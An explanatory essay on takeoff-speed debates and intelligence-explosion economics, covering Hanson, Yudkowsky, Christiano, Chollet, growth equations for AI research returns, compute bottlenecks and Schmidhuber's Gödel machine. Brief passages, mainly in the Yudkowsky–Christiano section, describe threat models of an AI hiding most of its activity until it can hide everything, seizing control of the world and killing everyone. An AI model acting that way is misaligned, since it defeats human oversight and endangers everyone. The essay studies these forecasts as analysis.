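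Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's abilities to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, doubling every two and a half hours. He reasoned that an AI able to take over a world of several billion people must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and that it would start out much less capable than a single person. Yudkowsky thought this was too fast. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would have to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to develop nanotechnology.

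He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. This was a substantial concession, because by Vinge's definitions a takeoff that takes years is soft. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but has been done before.

### Chalmers's premise and the speed of a takeoff

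Chalmers argued in 2010 that people would first build human-level AI, and that if their method could be extended, they could use it to build something slightly better. Each step assumed there would be no what he called "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. His argument did not require a secret project or a week-long takeoff.

The argument then relies on the proportionality thesis. In a later version that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can create, which is a feedback ratio of exactly 1. If the first AI is ten points better than its makers on some scale, its successor will be ten points better again.

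With that ratio, intelligence grows without limit, but the thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each takes two years, the AIs will gain ten points every two years forever, which is too steady to be an explosion. A hard takeoff requires the generations to become much shorter or the gains much larger. Someone could therefore accept everything Chalmers says and still agree with Hanson about speed.

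### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used *k* for the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three cases.

| Return | Argument | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 ("fizzle") | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | Even AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little, and life goes on much as before |
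| *k* slightly above 1 ("combustion") | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows steadily | AIs gradually take over more work, and growth speeds up for everyone |
| *k* well above 1 ("explosion") | People could never reinvest their discoveries in better brains, but an AI can | One AI rewrites its software, acquires more computers and soon builds its own advanced technology |

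In the first case, the returns might be logarithmic. If a million units of work yield an improvement of 6, because a million has six zeros, adding those 6 units to the work raises the improvement only to about 6.000003. The second case roughly describes Hanson's view, though Yudkowsky noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed this. Growth in that case would still be fast by ordinary standards, since Hanson expected the world economy to double in between a month and a year.

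The speed also depends on how soon each gain can be reinvested. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so it took two minutes to double. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI faces a similar delay if it needs a new chip factory. A hard takeoff would require quick improvements, such as rewriting code or renting existing computers, to sustain the process by themselves.

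Yudkowsky's best evidence for high returns came from the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. At the least, human intelligence didn't require a brain a hundred times as large. Von Neumann's brain was less than twice the size of an average person's, yet he produced far more than twice as much science.

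Another argument concerns the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is of little use, evolution should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, such as to the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting because light has become better value. Yudkowsky concluded that the returns on better thinking had not fallen sharply by the time humans evolved.

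He also asked whether evolution might have met diminishing returns and overcome them by selecting much more strongly for intelligence. He answered with a standard result from genetics. A mutation with an advantage of *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance and needs about 1,800 generations. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable, evolution would have almost stopped making them.

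This is good evidence against a steep barrier just below the human level, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that evolution selects for having more offspring, not for being better at designing minds. If people compete for mates by trying to be wittier, a tiny difference in ability can bring a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepted that any such competition would weaken his evidence.

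The other weakness is that the evidence stops at the human level, while a takeoff has to go far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected no barrier there because human thinking is visibly bad in many ways. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, for instance. He had used the same argument in 2008, when he estimated that correcting obvious waste could make the thinking part of science a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The flaws show that better minds are possible, but someone still has to work out how to build them.

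Yudkowsky also disputed the size of the task Hanson had set for the AI. Counting every synapse of seven billion people gives about 10²⁶ operations per second, but most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend years in school, repeat one another's work, sleep, and communicate slowly through speech. He suspected that civilisation's effective effort on a problem such as AI design was low enough for a moderately well-funded project to match. This is a reasonable objection to counting brains, but it doesn't address Hanson's point that progress depends on many kinds of specialised work, including supplying chips and electricity.

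### Chollet's objection from culture and science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the view of intelligence behind these arguments in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so an engineer can't simply increase it by improving the brain. A child who grows up without human contact doesn't become a capable adult, however good the child's brain is. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations left them. Chollet pointed out that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own, so he saw no reason to expect a slightly better brain to do it alone.

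The main reply, which Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson, compares humans with chimpanzees. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Culture is necessary, but some brains can make far more use of it than others. An AI doesn't have to start without culture either. Unlike a child raised in isolation, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

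In 2013, Yudkowsky discussed a weakness in the comparison with chimpanzees. We may be so far ahead of them because each of us is much cleverer, or because our ancestors crossed a threshold that let them accumulate knowledge. If the threshold explains most of the gap, that gain can happen only once, and a mind somewhat better than ours need not be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries produce better instruments and methods for making more discoveries. Yet in his judgement its progress has been roughly steady, even though the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially. He attributed this to each field using up its easier discoveries and to larger communities being harder to coordinate.

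Yudkowsky agreed that human science "scales extremely poorly" as more people join a field, but he mainly blamed bureaucracy and other human problems. An AI that can copy itself, along with everything it has learned, would avoid some of these problems. But copying a researcher doesn't make the remaining discoveries any easier, which is the other half of Chollet's explanation. Chollet's argument is therefore a stronger case for expecting diminishing returns than for concluding that self-improvement must be slow. Science has progressed steadily as its workforce doubled over decades, but nobody knows how fast it would progress if the workforce doubled every month.

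### Christiano's mediocre self-improver

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a case for gradual takeoff that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly less capable. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will probably come before one that is excellent at it. The mediocre AI will speed up research a little, which will help people build one that speeds it up more. The process may still run away, but it will start weakly, and people will be able to see it.

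Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world's output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano also pointed out that a slow takeoff would transform the world sooner than a fast one, because weaker AIs would have large effects before superintelligence arrived.

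Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a live commentary, published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He objected that this last point treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed date, when the two sides expect it at different times. He mainly expected the economy to grow by about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

He didn't deny that weaker AIs would come first. An hour before Fermi's pile could sustain a reaction, there was a pile that almost could, but it produced hardly any power. He accused Christiano of assuming that an AI with 95 per cent of the final technology would have at least 10 per cent of the final AI's impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10 per cent of humans' impact on the world. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players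 of Go, added only a little to earlier AI technology, but its playing strength jumped well above the previous trend.

He also described thresholds outside the AI. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from approval and manufacture. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason not to act until it can hide everything. In either case, steady improvement in the AI could have almost no visible effect for a long time and then a very large one.

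Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could miss many useful designs between chimpanzees and humans. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make useful systems and will look for those designs. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still shown that a small design change can add a huge range of abilities at once. He thought it would take "a specific miracle" for AI to transform the economy before anyone made such a change.

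Yudkowsky's examples show that steady technical progress can have sudden effects, but they are less convincing about AI research in particular. Few organisations had spent much on playing Go before DeepMind did, so there was room for a large jump. By contrast, many companies are competing to automate programming and research, where even a modest improvement is worth a lot of money.

AI systems have since begun to improve AI in small ways, as Christiano predicted. AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, is an example of the mediocre self-improver he expected to come before an excellent one. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected people to be able to find such precursors after the fact, and it doesn't show whether the remaining steps will be small.

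### What would tell the two sides apart

"Slow" and "fast" are poor labels for this disagreement. Hanson expected the economy to double within months, Christiano expected it to double over four years and then again in one year, and Yudkowsky was willing to defend a takeoff lasting two years. Any of these would leave governments very little time to react. They disagree mainly about whether weaker systems would change the world first and whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

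Christiano proposes the clearest test. If world output doubles in four years while people are still in charge, Yudkowsky's main forecast is wrong. Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky expects it to continue until AI takes over, Christiano expects it to continue until AI becomes more useful, and people who think AI will never matter much also expect it. Yudkowsky's forecast is therefore hard to confirm early enough to be useful.

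The gap between the leading AI project and its rivals is easier to watch. A new method that gives one company a lead that grows with each generation would support Yudkowsky, while competitors catching up every time would support Hanson. Large jumps would also be informative, especially if a small change to a model's design made it much better at many unrelated tasks. A jump on one neglected task, like AlphaGo's, would be weaker evidence.

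In later discussions, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. It is also better evidence about how fast AI was improving than about self-improvement, because people were still doing most of the research. A more direct test of self-improvement would be to hold the supply of chips fixed and measure whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

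## When returns are high enough for an explosion

Hanson asked in 1998 why a self-improving AI should get better faster than its remaining problems get harder. Economists now compare these two rates with an equation, a version of which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Several groups have recently applied it to AI research, usually holding the supply of chips fixed to find out whether better software alone could make each improvement in AI arrive sooner than the last.

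### The growth equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, such as the amount of useful work it gets from one chip, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. *S* then rises at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *c* · *S*¹⁻ᵇ · *R*.

The important number is *b*, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find; the constant *c* only sets the units. Each time *S* doubles, the effort required for another 1 per cent gain goes up by a factor of 2ᵇ. That effort stays the same if *b* is 0 and doubles if *b* is 1.

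The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times *S* doubles when total research effort doubles. One unit of effort raises *S* by *c* · *S*¹⁻ᵇ. Adding up these gains from a very low starting level gives

*S*ᵇ = *b* · *c* · *E*,

where *E* is all the effort so far. Doubling *E* doubles *S*ᵇ, so it multiplies *S* itself by 2 to the power of 1/*b*. That is 1/*b* doublings, and therefore *r* = 1/*b*.

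While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S*, and letting *c* absorb the change of units, gives

d*S*/d*t* = *c* · *S*²⁻ᵇ.

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to *S*¹⁻ᵇ. As the software improves, this rate rises if *r* is above 1 (*b* below 1) and falls if *r* is below 1. Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻¹ times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

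| *r* | *b* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 19% longer | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |

The same equation applies to Hanson's self-improving AI. If each improvement makes the AI 10 per cent faster, *r* is about 2 when each takes 5 per cent more work than the last, and about 0.5 when each takes 20 per cent more.

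Progress keeps speeding up only if *r* is above 1, but it can still be fast for a while when *r* is lower. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and that automation makes progress ten times as fast on the day it arrives. Progress slows from there, but it doesn't return to the old pace until the software is 10,000 times as efficient. Getting that far takes about two and a half years, compared with more than six and a half at the old pace.

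### What stops the acceleration

With *r* at 1.25, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into just under four years. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good. On fixed hardware, *r* and the feedback ratio *g* must both eventually fall below 1. It is uncertain how much software can improve before that happens.

Ord has a different objection. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can never fall below a week, at most 52 generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite gain, so the year's total is finite too, however fast the gains grow. Software could become infinitely good in a finite time only if the generations shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

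Ord uses two imaginary loops to show that this condition matters far more than the size of the gains. In the first, the gains are astronomically large, but the generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up without limit, so the AI never reaches infinity. In the second, each gain is smaller than the last, but the generations shorten slightly faster, and the AI reaches infinity in a finite time.

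Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the ordinary code around a language model, in seconds, but designing a better training method takes months, and designing a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI was shortening the generations, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

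His analysis also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If an AI's abilities grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity, although someone using the standard equation would conclude that the AI was heading there. An *r* above 1 is therefore evidence that progress will accelerate, but not of how far the acceleration will go.

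### How Eth and Davidson estimate the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the most detailed early case that *r* is high enough, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. When both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if software efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every nine, *r* is 1.5.

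Eth and Davidson measure software efficiency by how much computation an AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For language models, they cite an estimate that the computation needed for training halves about every eight months. The cost of running models of equal ability has halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settle on six months, roughly midway between the two figures. In other fields, training efficiency doubled every 25 days for a program that plays the video game Dota and every 16 months for image recognition. In a broader survey of algorithms, mostly outside AI, nearly half of the kinds studied had hardly improved.

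They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research workforce has grown, which would put *r* above 1. But the estimate of eight months for language models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every nine months, that interval alone would allow any *r* between 0.64 and 1.8.

Efficiency is also only part of software progress. ChatGPT was much more useful than the model it came from because further training had taught it to hold a conversation. Eth and Davidson admit they don't know how to quantify such gains, but including them would probably raise *r*. A more serious weakness is that they count people but not chips. AI companies' computing power grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

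### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent forecast based on such estimates. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. For *r*, it relies on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field.

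Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1. These figures suggest that acceleration is more likely than not, but they are far from establishing it.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation, which raises effort, *R*, to the power λ. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. In this equation, the returns are *r* = λ/*b*. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times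 as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Lowering it to 1 without changing *b* would reduce *r* to 0.99, and progress would no longer accelerate. If λ and *b* are both off by the same factor, *r* stays at 1.39, but progress takes about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace. The forecast therefore depends on the sizes of λ and *b* as well as on whether *r* is above 1.

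In the forecast, software also comes to double faster than a new generation of models can be trained. The third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. The authors suggest that companies could get round this by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, and that more efficient training would itself take less time, but they say it is unclear how far these methods can go. On Ord's analysis, training time is the limit that would be expected to stop the acceleration first.

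Chan and colleagues also discuss other reasons why the true *r* might differ from the estimates. It might be lower because some software improvements work well only with a great deal of computing power. The transformer, for example, is far better than earlier designs at large scale but only a little better at small scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind. The true *r* could also be higher, because the estimates leave out most improvements made after the main training. They are also based on counting a better AI as equivalent to more AIs, though a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

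Data could be another limit. If the supply of text on the internet keeps growing at its present rate, it will be too small after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of AI progress. Models can instead practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, as they already do in mathematics and programming. AI research is partly checkable in this way, because an AI can change a training program and measure the result. Biology is much less so, and AI could therefore improve faster at AI research than at other sciences.

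### Is the loop strong enough yet?

All these calculations start when AI takes over the research completely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the present, when people still do much of it. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems would speed up AI progress even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Full automation doesn't guarantee this acceleration, which could also begin before automation is complete.

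Their test multiplies three numbers together, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first is the return to research, meaning how fast software improves relative to the growth of research inputs, including chips. They put both growth rates at about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. The second is how much research effort increases when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The third is how much a model's score on that index rises as software improves. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points.

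Nobody has properly measured how much each extra point raises research productivity, so the researchers calculate that an explosion would require an increase of 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the reported gain works out to about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain itself. They also think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from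 GPT-1 to GPT-2.

This conclusion is uncertain because the available figures are too rough to show whether AI research passes the threshold. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that software improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. Using it would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would pass. But if AI has only made researchers twice as productive, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is below both thresholds.

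The paper offers another way to estimate the second number, based on the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers. It multiplies this share by a figure between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same model. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once AI researchers took up about half of the budget, but at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

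Cunningham and colleagues also dispute the idea that all software improves together. If AI can speed up only part of the work of training a model, Amdahl's law limits the gain, and the "growth spurt" stalls until AI can help with the rest. A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves, such as a kernel, reaches a limit. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with designing a new architecture.

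An acceleration could also be narrow if AI got rapidly better at the optimisation problems that speed up AI research but not much better at other work. AI research would then satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with little effect on the wider economy. This possibility makes a high *r* weaker evidence that superintelligence will follow, though narrow progress could still lead to a broader advance, such as a model that learns new skills from very few examples.

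### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than the economists. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is just to sustain itself. His reasons are that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far, but he still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

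Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but the economists' own rough figures suggest that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. If their threshold of 15 per cent is right, a loop too weak by a factor of 5 to 10 would have made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points. That is possible, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. The gap between Naam and the economists therefore comes largely from uncertain measurements of productivity.

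His argument from growing resources is weaker, because it fits a curve to a period when people and purchased chips supplied almost all the effort. Every growth model in which ideas get harder to find predicts that steady progress will require exponentially more effort. How much more determines *r*, which would be 2 if software improved fourfold a year while effort doubled, and 0.5 if software doubled while effort grew fourfold. In both cases, progress would look smooth, resources would rise exponentially and nobody would see a runaway process, because AI was not yet doing the research.

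Even the shape of such a curve can depend on the scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard measure of players' strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who claims that the returns to AI research are diminishing needs a reason for preferring one scale to another, and so do optimists who extend an exponential curve on their favourite benchmark.

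Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, called it cogent but noted that it rests on many assumptions. In introducing it, he also wrote that AI would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects even without an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, later questioned whether people concerned about AI safety should be arguing about an explosion at all.

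### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

Another weakness of the equation for *S* is that it treats effort as the only input to research. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and automation could increase research labour far more than the number of experiments.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 an AI uses on a research task that would take a person one working day. A token is a word or part of one. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, and if the AIs have no more chips for experiments than those people did, most of their ideas may have to wait to be tested.

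How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is high, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing better experiments, but when it is low, each input is of little use without the other.

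Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, both equal to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of σ and equal weights on the two inputs, the effective research effort *F* is given by

*F*ᵖ = ½*K*ᵖ + ½*L*ᵖ, where *p* = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is 0.5, *p* is −1 and the formula becomes 1/*F* = ½/*K* + ½/*L*. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the last term shrinks towards zero and *F* approaches 2, so unlimited research labour at most doubles the pace of progress. If σ is 0.8, *p* is −¼ and the limit is 2⁴, or 16. When σ is exactly 1, the formula doesn't work as written and *F* is instead √(*KL*), which grows without limit as *L* does.

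| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 330 times | no limit |

A sixteenfold increase would compress a year of progress into about three weeks, so progress could speed up dramatically even with an elasticity below 1. But even a million times as much labour raises effort only 14-fold. The limits of 2 and 16 also assume that computing and labour have equal weights. If computing has 80 per cent of the weight, the limits fall to 1.25 and 2.4.

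*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for more chips, and *r* must still be above 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* must be above 2. If it is below 1, effective effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

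### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee in response.

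The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace chips. But this figure assumes a unit of computing was as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014, though models grew enormously in between and results from small ones may not carry over to large ones.

So they tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without running more experiments adds nothing.

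The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell relative to wages, while the price of one experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages did. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them, and the data are too weak to support a choice. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate was likely to come out near zero whatever the companies did. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

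The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. A constant error would have little effect on the first estimate, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both estimates.

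### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms would ease the shortage of chips, because the same chips could then run more experiments. This argument works if experiments stay the same size, but it fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where companies use the same algorithms to train more powerful models and the experiments have to grow to match. A company that could run three experiments at the frontier before the improvement can still run only three afterward.

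Small experiments can ease the bottleneck if they predict what will happen in large models. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But this raises the number of experiments only once, so the bottleneck remains unless AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large models from smaller and smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think this continued improvement is plausible, because researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but they consider the evidence mixed.

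Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms improved training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the best improvements work only in large models, small experiments may miss them, and a company with a fixed number of chips may gain little from further discoveries. But researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because their companies were building ever larger models. An AI limited to fixed hardware might look for and find a different kind of improvement.

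AI could also lead to more and better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, in which AI improves chip design and automates the factories that make chips. These loops could cause an explosion even if the software loop were too weak to do so. They would work more slowly, because factories take years to build. Better AI is also already earning its makers more money to spend on chips. A strong compute bottleneck is therefore better evidence against a takeoff lasting weeks or months than against one lasting years.

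### The experiment that would settle it

Past spending can't show what a thousandfold increase in research labour would do, because no company has ever had one. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies test this directly by giving their research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. Since human researchers are expensive, a company could vary the number of AI agents instead. A cheaper substitute would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

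Doubling labour is probably too small a change to reveal the elasticity. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58. Managers are unlikely to guess accurately enough to tell these apart, and a small trial might not distinguish them either. A tenfold increase in labour, which only AI agents make affordable, would multiply research effort by 1.8 and 4.6 respectively, and these would be much easier to distinguish.

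The company would also have to run the trial with models of several sizes, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ over whether larger models require larger experiments. If extra agents helped as much with large models as with small ones, on the same computing budget, that would favour the first version and make a software-driven explosion more plausible. If their advantage disappeared as the models grew, that would favour the second. To interpret either result, the company would need to measure how much each team had really improved its model.

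## Can a program tell that its new version is better?

A program that rewrites its own code needs a way to decide which changes to keep. If it keeps a harmful change, the damaged version writes the next one, so losses can build up just as gains can. AlphaEvolve relies on tests that people write for each problem, but a program that improved itself without people would need a reliable check of its own.

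### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The strictest check is a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One does its job, such as controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. Its designers also give it a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code and whatever they know about its surroundings. The axioms include a utility function, a formula for how much the machine can expect to achieve in the rest of its life. The searcher tries out possible rewrites until it can prove this statement about one of them:

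expected utility if the machine makes this rewrite now > expected utility if it doesn't.

The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the statement includes the possibility that a machine that turns down a rewrite will keep searching and find a better one, so the proof has to show that making the change now beats waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that if the machine's axioms are consistent, it can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one.

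Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the change takes a moment to make and saves time whenever the subroutine runs afterwards. But this only optimises a subsystem. It is much harder to prove that a new way of solving problems will work better than the old one.

### Why useful proofs are rare

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that adopts only changes it can prove are improvements would therefore have to pass over some real ones, even with unlimited computing power. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its results have a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber thought this mattered little in practice, because a real machine deals with a limited number of events, not every possible program.

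Time is a more serious obstacle. The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs, and the longer a program is, the smaller its share of the time. If the programming language has ten instructions and the program that would generate the right proof is 20 instructions long, that program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the searcher's time. Even if it runs in a microsecond, finding the proof could take about three million years. Schmidhuber proved that his method slows down no faster than necessary as problems get harder, but that guarantee ignores constant factors, even one as large as 10²⁰. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would have to find the first proof with the slow one.

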